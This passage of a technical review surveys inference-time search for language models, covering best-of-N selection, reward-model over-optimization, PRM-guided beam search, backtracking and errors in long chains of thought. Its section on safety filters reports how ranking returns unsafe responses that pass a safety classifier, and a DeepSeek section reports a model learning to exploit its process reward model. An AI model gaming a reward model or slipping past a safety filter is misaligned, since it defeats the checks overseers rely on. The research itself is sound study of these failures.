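| Adjusted score | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at 512 samples by 9.6 points. In Yu and colleagues' table, accuracy with the penalty is 1.5 points lower at 512 samples than at its peak, although they write that it rose steadily as N increased. They also report a gain of 15.5%, measured from the reward model's result at 512 samples to the best result with the penalty.

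On the two harder sets, the program did best when it picked the most familiar-looking answer without using the reward model. This suggests that the reward model helped little on those problems, or made results worse. On BIG-Bench Hard, only 1.7% of the answers selected by the reward model's score were correct.

Familiarity may partly reflect whether an answer uses the right format. Yu and colleagues describe a wordy answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000, even though it contained an arithmetic mistake and ignored the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. A short, correct answer to another question rose from 976th to first. In both cases, the answer that followed the format gained, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better reasoning.

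The method requires training the predictor and then running two extra passes through a network for every candidate, which adds about as much computation as the original scoring. λ must also be set, though values from 0.6 to 0.8 all worked well on GSM8K. With the predictors that reproduced the reward model's internal state most closely, the method chose slightly worse answers, apparently because those predictors could predict unusual answers too.

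The penalty for unfamiliar answers may discard correct solutions that take an original approach, and these tests don't measure that loss directly. The method also offers little protection against a loophole that the generator produces often. The predictor is trained on the generator's own answers, which will include the loophole, so the loophole won't register as unfamiliar.

### A safety filter in front of a reward model

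Many systems use two learned verifiers. A safety model rejects harmful responses, and a reward model ranks the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that selection by the reward model can magnify the safety model's mistakes. The paper calls it safety hacking when the returned response passes the safety model but is unsafe.

Suppose 1% of all samples are unsafe, pass the filter, and score higher than every safe response. Best-of-N returns one of them whenever it draws at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N, or 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500. The filter's average accuracy doesn't measure this risk, because it is computed over ordinary samples, while best-of-N selects the highest-scoring ones. The risk depends on how often unsafe responses that pass the filter reach the very top scores, compared with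 safe ones.

Wachi and colleagues measured the effect by drawing 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, and a reward model called Beaver ranked the remaining ones. The researchers used a third model, the HarmBench classifier, to determine which responses were actually unsafe, so the results also depend on its accuracy.

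The share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. Most of the unsafe responses at 256 samples were returned because Beaver scored them higher than a safe alternative. These made up 11.7% of all returned responses. In another 1.6%, none of the samples was safe.

Wachi and colleagues then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the same responses and filter. With Skywork, the unsafe share fell from 9.1% with one sample to 6.8% with 256. The filter made the same mistakes in both runs, so the difference came entirely from the ranking. A second verifier can partly make up for a blind spot in a filter, unlike one in unit tests, provided it doesn't favour the mistakes the filter misses.

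They also tested a remedy that limits how strongly the program may favour any group of responses. Let κ be the share of unsafe responses among those that pass the filter, and let C measure how concentrated the selection is, with C = 1 for a random choice. The chance of returning an unsafe response then differs from κ by at most

√((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

This limit doesn't depend on the number of samples, so drawing more can't make an unsafe response almost certain. But the limit is fairly loose. If κ is 2% and C is 2, the chance of an unsafe response could still be as high as 16%. Since the remedy can't identify the unsafe responses, it can't eliminate them.

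With Beaver, the remedy kept the unsafe share closer to what a random choice among the accepted responses would give. With Skywork, the unsafe share at 256 samples was 8.7%, against 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N, probably because the remedy also weakened the effect of a ranking that favoured safe responses. To choose between the remedy and ordinary best-of-N, a programmer would have to know whether the reward model favours safe or unsafe responses, which again requires a more trustworthy judge.

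The theory covers only complete responses drawn independently. Wachi and colleagues think searches that use scores to steer later generation may amplify a filter's errors more strongly, but they didn't test any such searches.

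## Beam search guided by a process reward model

Best-of-N sampling scores only finished answers, while beam search scores partial solutions after every step and can't return to one it has dropped. Wachi and colleagues expected a verifier's errors to do more harm in this kind of search.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested guided beam search on mathematics problems. The guided search did much better than plain sampling when each method produced one finished solution per problem, but much worse when each produced 32.

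### Scores for unfinished solutions

At each step, the program keeps the best b of K partial solutions and has the generator write K/b continuations of each. It repeats this until all b solutions have reached an answer. In the main tests K/b was 8, so a search that finished 32 solutions chose among 256 candidates at each step.

Yu, Li and Wang tried two verifiers. The first, an outcome-supervised value model, estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. It learned from complete solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right. The second, a process reward model, learned from Math-Shepherd, a public set of solutions with automatic labels for every step. The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, both small and now old.

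MATH sorts its problems into five difficulty levels. To create a distribution shift, Yu, Li and Wang left Level 4 or Level 5 out of the training data for DeepSeekMath and its verifiers, then tested on the missing level. The table shows the guided search's coverage minus that of plain sampling, in percentage points.

| Verifier and finished solutions | Level 4 | Level 4, held out | Level 5 | Level 5, held out |
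|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-supervised, 1 | +17.7 | +14.1 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome-supervised, 32 | −19.3 | −25.8 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +13.5 | +8.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −43.8 | −46.1 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

At 32 solutions, holding out a level widened the outcome-supervised verifier's deficit by 6.5 points on Level 4 and 8.9 on Level 5. The process reward model's deficit was much larger to begin with, possibly because Math-Shepherd's labels are noisy and sometimes missing, but it grew by only 2.3 and 1.3 points. The test set has 500 problems, or about 100 per level, so a change of one or two points is only one or two problems.

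The wider deficits are partly due to the generator. It hadn't trained on the missing level either, so it probably wrote fewer correct steps, which makes them harder for a verifier to find. The same pattern appears when no level is held out. With the outcome-supervised verifier, the deficit at 32 solutions rose from 3.1 points on Level 1 to 23.9 on Level 5, even though guided search is supposed to help most on hard problems.

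The comparison also gave guided search an advantage, because it matched the number of finished solutions and not the amount of computation. Guided search wrote eight candidates for each partial solution it kept, so it generated roughly eight times as much text. Part of its lead at one solution must come from that extra text, and its deficit at 32 solutions would probably be larger at equal computation.

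### Coverage and accuracy

Coverage favours plain sampling. Suppose plain sampling solves a problem in 1 of 32 attempts and guided search solves it in 20 of 32. Coverage counts both as a success, but a user of plain sampling without an answer key would have to find the one correct attempt among the 32. If a proof checker can identify it, coverage equals accuracy, as Yu, Li and Wang point out. Brown and colleagues' results showed that reward models often fail to identify it.

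Three papers compare the methods by the accuracy of the single answer returned. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 23 mathematical reasoning problems. None of its guided tree searches beat best-of-N, although they used more compute. The table adds results on MATH problems from *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) and *Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025). All four generators are small.

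| Generator | Source | Best-of-N | Guided beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 candidates | Joo and Klabjan | 75.2% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 candidates | Joo and Klabjan | 76.8% | 76.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 candidates | Joo and Klabjan | 63.4% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 candidates | Joo and Klabjan | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Li and colleagues | 61% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Li and colleagues | 62% | 56% |

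By this measure, guided beam search and plain sampling perform about equally well, and which does better depends on the generator. Guided beam search looks much worse in Yu, Li and Wang's test because the test uses a perfect judge of final answers, which makes up for plain sampling's main weakness.

### A dropped solution can't come back

To find out why the guided search failed, Yu, Li and Wang took partial solutions from unsolved problems and had the generator complete each one 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH. They called a partial solution valid if any completion reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to generation if the generator produced no valid candidate at some step, and to selection if it produced valid candidates but the verifier kept none of them. Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of failures.

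This analysis covers only the outcome-supervised verifier, and its labels are rough. A partial solution that leads to the right answer once in 50 tries has a 28% chance of being labeled valid, because one correct completion out of 16 is enough. A completion can also reach the right number through faulty reasoning. But selection caused so many of the failures that these labeling errors are unlikely to change the conclusion.

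Selection errors do so much damage in beam search because a discarded partial solution cannot be recovered. If a valid partial solution survives each selection with probability 0.95, and the selections are independent, it survives 20 steps with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. Raising that to 90% would require a survival rate of about 99.5% per step. By contrast, best-of-N uses the verifier to select only once, and a model that searches in its chain of thought can return to an idea it rejected.

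Real selections aren't independent, which can make the search succeed more often. Suppose a valid solution always survives on half the problems and survives each step with probability 0.90 on the other half. The average is still 0.95, but the search now keeps a valid solution to the end on 56% of problems. A verifier with errors concentrated on a few kinds of problem therefore causes fewer failures overall than one with the same average error rate whose errors are spread evenly.

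Keeping more solutions offers some protection, but generating more candidates offers little. When Yu, Li and Wang raised the number of candidates, K, and left the number of solutions kept, b, at 8, coverage didn't improve and sometimes fell. They also examined the first selection alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had a valid one, but the verifier's success at keeping a valid candidate barely rose and sometimes declined.

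A partial remedy was to draw candidates at random, with higher-scored ones more likely to be chosen, instead of always keeping the best-scored ones. This raised the share of selections that kept a valid candidate by about 2 points on GSM8K and by 5 to 12 points on the held-out levels. These figures don't measure how many more problems the search would solve.

### Many wrong candidates, one lucky score

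Joo and Klabjan offer a mathematical reason why extra candidates help so little. They write the verifier's score as

score = true value + bias + noise

and call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. In the simplest case, the search keeps only the top candidate. It goes wrong whenever a non-viable candidate outscores every viable one. For any cutoff λ, the probability of this is at least

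Φ(λ/σ)^v × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^w]

Here v and w are the numbers of viable and non-viable candidates, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Γ is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before noise is added. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first factor is the probability that no viable candidate receives noise above λ. The second is the probability that at least one non-viable candidate receives enough noise to make up for its deficit.

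Suppose that, before noise, one viable candidate scores two standard deviations of the noise above every non-viable candidate. With noise, it scores below a single non-viable candidate about 8% of the time, but below at least one of 63 about 62% of the time, because noise usually raises at least one of the 63 scores by a lot. If the search keeps the best 16 of the 64 candidates, it still drops the viable one about 10% of the time. A weak generator makes this worse by producing fewer viable candidates and more non-viable ones. These risks compound over successive steps, as in the 20-step example.

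The argument assumes that the bias is bounded and that the noise is normal and independent across candidates. Joo and Klabjan also assume that both shrink as the solution gets longer, because the outcome becomes clearer. Cinquin and colleagues, however, found that process reward models became less reliable at greater depth. The bound for a single step holds either way, since it uses only the noise at that step.

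The definition of "viable" limits the argument more seriously. A reasoning model can write that its last step was wrong and start over, so almost any partial solution has some continuation that reaches a correct answer. The argument applies best to generators that rarely correct themselves, like the small models in these experiments.

Li and colleagues found evidence of lucky scores in best-of-N sampling. For most problems, the highest-scoring wrong answer appeared fewer than five times among the samples, and common wrong answers rarely scored highest. Like Yu, Wu and Block, they attribute this to reward models misjudging unfamiliar answers. Their Monte Carlo tree searches worked better with five branches per state than with more, and with trees three or five steps deep than with deeper ones.

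### Spreading the beam

If similar partial solutions get similar errors, a beam full of near-copies can fail all at once. Joo and Klabjan's method, maximin search, chooses the set of candidates that maximizes

total score − B × √(sum of similarities)

The sum runs over every ordered pair in the set, including each candidate paired with itself. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1. B sets how large the verifier's errors might be. The subtracted term is the largest total error the set could have if errors vary smoothly from one candidate to similar ones.

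Two nearly identical candidates that score 0.90 each have similarities that sum to 4, so the set is worth 1.80 − 2B. Two unrelated candidates that score 0.90 and 0.80 are worth 1.70 − 1.41B, which is more once B exceeds about 0.17. The program re-estimates B at each step from how much the scores vary within each solution.

The argument for this remedy uses a bound that treats errors as independent, while the remedy's penalty targets errors that similar candidates share. Both kinds of error probably occur, but a good result for maximin search doesn't confirm the bound.

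Joo and Klabjan report an average improvement of 17% to 35% over ordinary guided beam search. These gains are relative, and much of the improvement comes from AIME, a set of hard competition problems. On one AIME test with 30 problems, accuracy doubled from 4.4% to 8.9%, a gain of little more than one problem. For another AIME test, the paper's text gives larger gains than its results table. On MATH-500, the method gained 0.6 to 4.4 points over guided beam search and 0.4 to 4.4 points over best-of-N. It needs no training and added less than 1% to the running time, so even a small gain may be worthwhile.

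### Why DeepSeek gave up step scores and tree search

DeepSeek-R1 learned to search by being rewarded for correct final answers. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025) describes two other approaches that the team tried and abandoned.

One approach the team tried was training with a process reward model. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale. The model being trained also learned to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model to prevent this took extra computation and complicated the training process.

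The other was Monte Carlo tree search. The model tagged its reasoning steps, and the team used a search guided by a value model to find answers, then trained both models on the results before searching again. AlphaZero had improved in a similar way, but text offers far more possible continuations than a chess position does. The team limited how far the search could extend each state, but the model then tended to get stuck on solutions that were only locally good. Every step of the search also depended on the value model, which was hard to improve.

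The supplement gives no figures for either failure, and the team says neither approach is ruled out. The team accepts that a process reward model can rank finished answers or guide a search, and that tree search with an already trained value model can improve results at run time. Its experience is therefore evidence against these methods mainly as ways to train a reasoning model, and weaker evidence about using them in a scaffold around a model that is already trained.

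According to another passage in the supplement, a model that writes long chains of thought may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, so a partial chain is a poor guide to the final result. Beam search could therefore discard a chain that scores low after a wrong step but was about to correct itself. Scoring a generator's steps from outside gets harder as the generator gets better at learned in-context search.

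Learned search can also be less accurate than search run from outside. On a test of commonsense questions, Li and colleagues report 64.8% accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using about 3,600 tokens per question. Their own scaffold scored 72.0% with about 1,100 tokens, using the math model from which that version was trained. The scaffold samples whole solutions, groups them by final answer and adds up the scores in each group, so a rare answer is less likely to win because of a single high score.

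### Random steps backwards

Beam search cannot return to a branch it has pruned, so an obvious remedy is to let it backtrack. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) uses two toy examples to show why backtracking matters.

In one example, a generator writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and any string without a *c* is acceptable. The verifier is nearly perfect but overrates strings that end in *a* by 10%. A program that samples letter by letter in proportion to the scores then picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This is barely noticeable in 100 letters, but in 10,000 letters it produces about 5,238 *a*'s instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations too many. Every string is still acceptable, so the error is in the mix of outputs, but it shows how a small bias builds up with length.

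In the other example, the verifier's score reflects everything except the latest step, so it can't help choose the next step. One step later the score shows whether the choice was good, but a search that only moves forward can't use that information.

The VGB algorithm treats writing as a random walk on the tree of partial answers. At each step it either adds a piece of text or erases the last one, with probabilities that depend on the generator and the verifier. If the algorithm can score finished answers exactly, the walk in the long run returns them in the right proportions, even when the scores for unfinished answers are somewhat inaccurate. This holds for a broad class of errors, and the output doesn't get worse as answers get longer.

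The guarantee covers sampling from the right distribution, not finding the single best answer, and the walk uses extra computation to move back and forth. Rohatgi and colleagues tested the walk on tasks such as writing balanced brackets and test cases for Python programs, where it reproduced the intended distribution better than simple sampling methods. Those tests don't show how much it would help on the competition problems where guided beam search fails.

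### Scoring doubtful steps again

A program can also try to detect bad scores before acting on them. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) describes a beam search in which the process reward model gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct one. Song, Ma and colleagues then scored each step several times, switching off random parts of the reward model each time. The scores for the wrong step had a variance of 0.032, and those for the correct step had a variance of 0.001.

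If a candidate's scores vary a lot but it might still be among the best, their search scores it again and uses the average. Rescoring adds little time, because writing one step took about as long as 18 scorings. In tests with generators of up to 8 billion parameters, the method did better than best-of-N and ordinary beam search at most budgets.

They also compare how losses grow with the number of steps T. Suppose unfamiliar candidates appear in a fraction ε of steps, the verifier picks wrongly in those steps with probability ρ, and each wrong pick lowers the chance of success by Δ. An ordinary search then loses T × ε × ρ × Δ, which is 10 percentage points for 20 steps with ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.05. With repeated scoring, the loss grows no faster than about √(T ln T) if the number of scorings per candidate rises in proportion to the step number.

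This result holds only if repeated scores average out to the true value, so the method does not protect against the systematic loopholes that cause the worst over-optimization in best-of-N sampling.

### Naming the decision that failed

A score shows that something is wrong but not which step to change. In *CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the verifier returns a conflict, a set of earlier decisions that can't all appear in the same correct solution. The program jumps straight back to the latest decision in that set. It also stores the conflict and rejects any later candidate that repeats it.

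One example is a Game of 24 with 1, 3, 4 and 6. The model calculates 1 + 3 = 4, then 4 + 6 = 10, and finally 4 + 10 = 14. No combination of 4, 4 and 6 makes 24, so the verifier marks only the first step as wrong. The program returns directly to that step instead of working back from the last one, as an ordinary search would. The model can then find 6 / (1 − 3/4) = 24.

Song, Xu and colleagues prove that, under four strict conditions, the search never discards a correct solution and always finds one if one exists. Every conflict must be genuine, the verifier must never reject the beginning of a correct solution, the generator must eventually propose every legal step, and the search must have no budget limit. Their language-model tests didn't meet all of these conditions because the program requested only four candidates per decision and stopped after 32 verifier calls.

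The first test of CORE used no language model. It used 2,000 puzzles that require colouring a graph so that no two connected points have the same colour. With 18 points, CORE needed almost as many verifier calls as going back one step at a time. With 30 points, it cut the median number of calls from 223.5 to 134.5. All the methods solved every puzzle.

Averaged over five kinds of task, CORE succeeded 75.9% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B and 84.2% with Qwen3-8B, both small language models, compared with 72.5% and 81.8% for Tree of Thoughts. CORE also made fewer verifier calls with both models. The gain was largest in Blocks World (6 and 5 points), where a program can check every move, and smallest on GSM8K (1.8 and 0.6 points), where the verifier often couldn't judge a step written in ordinary words.

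Exact conflicts can also take a lot of computation to find. To prove that 4, 4 and 6 can't make 24, the verifier has to try every combination, and a program that can do this could solve the original puzzle without a language model. CORE is more useful when explaining a failure is much easier than finding a solution.

An uncertified guess about the cause may be nearly as useful. When Song, Xu and colleagues let the program use such guesses as hints instead of firm rules, Qwen2.5-7B's average success fell by one point, to 74.9%, and the search made about 30% more verifier calls. A model that searches in its own chain of thought depends on such guesses because it has to work out for itself which earlier step was wrong.

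## Competition mathematics in one long chain of thought

A model that searches in its own chain of thought may build on an early mistake for pages before detecting it, if it ever does. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this causes a model to fail at competition mathematics, and whether deleting the mistake and letting the model try again helps.

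### Finding the first wrong commitment

The study used 1,500 problems that at least one of four models got wrong, with a chain of thought from each model on each problem. The models have 4 to 120 billion parameters, were released in 2025, and are now well behind the strongest models.

They split every chain at its paragraph breaks. Another language model, GLM-4.7, then read the chain with the correct answer and marked the earliest paragraph that contained a wrong commitment. The commitment could be a false assumption, an unjustified leap or an oversimplification, but it had to severely limit what the model solving the problem could do afterwards. Small slips in arithmetic didn't count. In one geometry problem, the solving model assumed early on that the corners of a polygon lay on a common circle, and the rest of the solution depended on it. Two people checked 100 of the labels and reached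 93% agreement.

| Model | Failed chains | Share with a wrong commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 169 | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 121 | 91.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 108 | 87.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86 | 80.2% |
| All | 484 | 89.0% |

The 89% is partly to be expected, because a wrong solution has to go wrong somewhere and GLM-4.7 was prompted to identify exactly one such step, though it could also report finding none. The problems were also selected for being hard. The lower share for the largest model may mean that its failures more often had other causes, or that its mistakes were subtle enough for GLM-4.7 to miss.

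The labels don't always predict the outcome either. When Chen and colleagues later prepared training data, they threw out 406 chains that reached the right answer despite a wrong commitment that GLM-4.7 labeled as never corrected, and 343 that failed despite one it labeled as corrected. Together these made up 16% of the usable chains. They also dropped 270 failures without a wrong commitment, but they can't have filtered the 484 failures in the table this way, because all of them would then have a wrong commitment.

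### Cutting the chain before the mistake

A restart test gives better evidence that the early mistake matters. Chen and colleagues truncated failed chains at different points and had the same model continue from there. The table shows how often the continuation reached the right answer.

| Model | Cut before the wrong commitment | Cut at a later self-check | Cut at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
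| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

A self-check here is a passage in which the model questions the wrong assumption or something that follows from it, or tries a different approach. At these points, gpt-oss-20b recovered less than half as often with the mistake still in its context as it did when the mistake was gone.

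More than four out of five restarts still failed, though, even when the chain of thought was cut before the mistake. The model may have made the same mistake again, or the problem may have been too hard for it. The test also has no comparison with a fresh start, so we can't tell whether the correct paragraphs before the cut were worth keeping.

Chen and colleagues turned the test into a method by training a 4-billion-parameter model to read a chain, guess where the wrong commitment is, and estimate the chance that the chain will recover. If the estimate is 60% or more, an outside program leaves the chain alone. Below 60%, the program cuts the chain just before the suspected mistake and has the reasoning model continue from there. At 10% or less, it also makes the sampling more random or adds a sentence telling the reasoning model to start over. The reasoning model still does the search, but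 the program can force it to backtrack.

On four mathematics competitions and a set of hard science questions, the method raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.6% for the 4B model, from 64.5% to 69.1% for the 8B model and from 67.0% to 68.5% for the 20B model. For the 120B model, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 79.2%. It also used 20% to 39% more tokens than the chains it was compared with, so part of the gain may come from extra computation.

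Chen and colleagues suggest that a strong model's chains are often nearly right, so a cut can throw away good work. The detector was also weaker on large models. It reported a wrong commitment in 99% of the test chains it was given from the 4B model, but in only 56% of those from the 120B model. When it reported one, it named the exact paragraph 29% of the time and came within three paragraphs 55% of the time. A stronger detector might do better, but this one only slightly outperformed always cutting a quarter of the way through. On four of the five benchmarks, the 20B model scored 73.9% with the detector and 72.6% with the fixed cut.

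### Continuing from a wrong start

Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, measured the effect another way. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 the first 100 to 1,600 tokens of its own failed solutions to AIME 2024 problems and let it continue. The model reached the right answer less often as the wrong beginning got longer, even though it had plenty of tokens left. They call this tunnel vision, and their remedy is to train a model to write several chains in parallel and merge them.

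Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on the same small model in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. They used 131 questions that the model got right only some of the time, and gave it the beginning of a wrong solution or, as a control, of a correct one. Its accuracy was 50.3% with no beginning, 38.3% with the first 30% of a wrong solution, and 70.3% with the first 30% of a correct one. The content of the beginning therefore matters, not just its length. But the model still recovered from a wrong start more than a third of the time, so "tunnel vision" is somewhat too strong a name for the effect on these questions.

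Kim and colleagues mainly wanted to train a model to recover. Standard reinforcement learning gives a model little practice at this. GRPO compares each attempt at a problem with the group's average, so the model learns nothing when all attempts succeed. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 attempts in a group succeed 44% of the time. They therefore looked for rare failures on 2,147 problems that the model almost always solved. They cut each failed solution at a point from which the model succeeded about half the time, and trained the model to continue from there.

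| Training | Average on five benchmarks | No beginning | First 30% of a wrong solution | First 30% of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Same problems, from the start | 40.7% | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| New problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Same problems, from wrong beginnings | 44.5% | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

Training on new, harder problems raised overall accuracy almost as much, but the trained model handled a wrong start slightly worse than the untrained one. A model can apparently improve at mathematics by making fewer early mistakes, without getting better at detecting them.

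The model trained to recover from wrong beginnings benefited less from correct ones, probably because it had learned to rely less on the preceding text. The choice between these training methods therefore depends partly on how often the model's early steps are wrong, which may not be very often for strong models on ordinary problems. Kim and colleagues tested only one small model, so it's unclear whether the trade-off is the same for larger ones.

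### When remembering failures beats starting afresh

A failed attempt in the context can hurt, as these experiments show, but it can also help if the model learns what to avoid. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) worked out conditions under which a model that keeps its failed attempts in context needs far fewer attempts than one that starts over each time.

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, each step offers two options, and the model picks the right one with probability 0.7. An independent attempt succeeds with probability 0.7^20, or about 0.0008, so independent sampling needs about 1,250 attempts on average. Now suppose the model can always identify the first wrong step after a failure, and takes the other option at that step in later attempts. It then fails at most once per step, so it needs at most 21 attempts. If it also keeps the correct steps before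 the error, it needs about seven attempts on average, because its first choice is wrong at about 0.3 × 20 = 6 of the steps. With 40 steps, independent sampling would need about 1.6 million attempts on average, while a model that detects errors perfectly would need at most 41.

The theorem replaces perfect detection with weaker assumptions:

- From any correct partial solution, the model takes a correct next step with probability at least γ.
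- After each failed attempt, the model names one step as wrong. Once the same first mistake has appeared in m earlier failures, it names that mistake with probability at least p. Otherwise it may name a later step on the same wrong path.
- Each time the model names a step, it becomes less likely to take that step again. The step's weight relative to the alternatives is multiplied by e^(−η).
- The model never resumes from a partial solution that contains a step it has already named.

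With probability at least 1 − δ, the model then finds a correct solution within a number of attempts on the order of

n × W × m + n × W × log(1/γ) / (p × η) + log(1/δ) / p²

Here n is the number of steps and W is the largest number of options at any step. The formula leaves out some logarithmic factors and gives only a loose upper limit. This limit grows in proportion to n, while the number of independent attempts can grow exponentially. In the version for problems with several correct solutions, the limit rises with the number of solutions, although having more solutions should make a problem easier.

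Wolf and colleagues also prove that if the model detects its errors too late in an n-step solution, its chance of a correct first step doesn't improve for about the first 2^(n/2) attempts. The proof assumes that the model can attribute errors only to steps in the second half until it has ruled out all the wrong ones there, and that every wrong beginning in the first half has at least two continuations. In the 20-step example, the delay is about a thousand attempts, because a wrong first step leads to 1,024 different partial solutions that reach the second half, and ruling out one of them leaves the rest in place.

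Between these extremes, the amount of computation depends on how quickly the model identifies an error. If it does so up to Δ steps after the first mistake, the middle term of the formula is multiplied by 1 + W + W² + … + W^Δ. With two options per step (W = 2), this factor is 15 for a delay of three steps and 2,047 for a delay of ten.

Rewarding steps that look right is riskier than rejecting steps that look wrong. Wolf and colleagues show that making a wrong step more likely, at a point where the model could still have gone right, always lowers its chance of success. Their theorem allows for a limited number of correct steps being rejected by mistake.

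None of this shows that learned in-context search beats scaffolded search, because the theorem compares in-context search with independent sampling. Wolf and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of an exponential gain for a tree search that deletes failed branches from the context. The theorem also measures attempts rather than computation, and each new attempt takes more computation when the chain keeps all the failed ones.

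### How well do real models meet the assumptions?

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the model can name the first mistake. To test this, Wolf and colleagues put a single calculation error into a chain of arithmetic or the solution of a linear equation and asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, to find it. The model often named the right step, and when it was wrong, it usually named one a few steps later. However, a wrong sum can be checked immediately, whereas a false assumption in a geometry problem may look fine until much later.

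Chen and colleagues' detector gives a rough idea of the harder case. It identified the right paragraph 66% of the time in chains of up to ten paragraphs, but only 5.5% of the time in chains of more than 60. The detector was a separate model trained for this task, so a reasoning model might judge its own chain better or worse. If its accuracy falls with length in the same way, p isn't constant, and the theorem guarantees less on long problems, where the advantage over independent sampling should be greatest. Wolf and colleagues point out that the number of attempts stays manageable if p falls only polynomially with length.

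They also looked for signs of learning from failure in real chains. They cut chains written by two small versions of DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) about every 1,000 tokens and made the model answer immediately, 100 times at each cut. In chains that ended in the right answer, the share of correct answers generally rose, with some reversals. In failed chains it fluctuated but stayed low. Most self-corrections, such as when the model writes "wait", changed the chance of success only slightly, though some lowered it and a few raised it a great deal.

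The model often goes back to a starting point it has already rejected. Wolf and colleagues collected failed chains on AIME 2025 and counted those in which the model did this repeatedly.

| Version of DeepSeek-R1 | Most probable token each time | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 83% | 48% |
| 7B | 52% | 38% |
| 14B | 44% | 28% |

Some randomness helps a model break out of a loop, and larger models loop less. These models are all small, so the figures may be much lower for current ones. The table doesn't establish Wolf and colleagues' claim that loops cause many of the failures, because it gives no looping rate for successful chains, and a model that is already failing may start to repeat itself.

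### Branches that the model never tries

A model can waste effort by looping through branches it has already seen, and it can also skip branches altogether. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that reasoning models do both because they don't search systematically, and that this doesn't show on easy problems.

Their argument uses a tree in which every decision has two options and m of the endpoints are solutions. A systematic search visits every branch and can't miss. Suppose instead that the model considers both options at each decision with probability q, and otherwise overlooks one of them for good. If the tree is d decisions deep, they give the chance of finding a solution as

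1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.9 and ten solutions, the model succeeds 99% of the time at a depth of 10, 77% at a depth of 20 and 15% at a depth of 40. On a benchmark with problems up to a depth of 10, this model would look almost perfect, and its decline at greater depths would look sudden even though q is the same at every depth. The formula assumes that the model misses each solution independently. If solutions share an early branch, missing that branch means missing all of them, so the real decline would probably start sooner.

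Lu and colleagues studied such carelessness by having models write their reasoning in a fixed format that a program could check step by step. In a Game of 24 with 2, 8, 12 and 13, one model kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which makes 19. Another repeated the same loop 90 times and ran out of tokens. Elsewhere, models went back to the wrong branch, used information they had already changed, or forgot most of their attempts when asked to list them.

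They measured the overall effect by asking six models to list every different ordering of a set of items, some of them identical. The models found a smaller share of the orderings as the lists got longer. The share fell sooner for the smaller models but eventually fell for all six, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025. Some of this decline may be due to the length of the answer. Eight different items have 40,320 orderings, and the three smallest models could write at most 32,768 tokens.

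### Which bad habits do the damage?

*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) inserted bad habits into chains on purpose to test which ones cause failures, because counting them in failed chains doesn't show this. The benchmark has 900 logic puzzles played on grids. In Bridges, for example, the player connects numbered islands so that each has the right number of bridges and all the islands are linked. In Undead, the player places monsters so that the right number can be seen along each line of sight, some of which bounce off mirrors.

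DeepSeek V3.2 received about the first 15% of a correct solution, either unchanged or with a mistake inserted, and had to finish the puzzle from there. Each test used 300 puzzles.

| What they inserted | Change on Bridges | Change on Undead |
|---|---|---|
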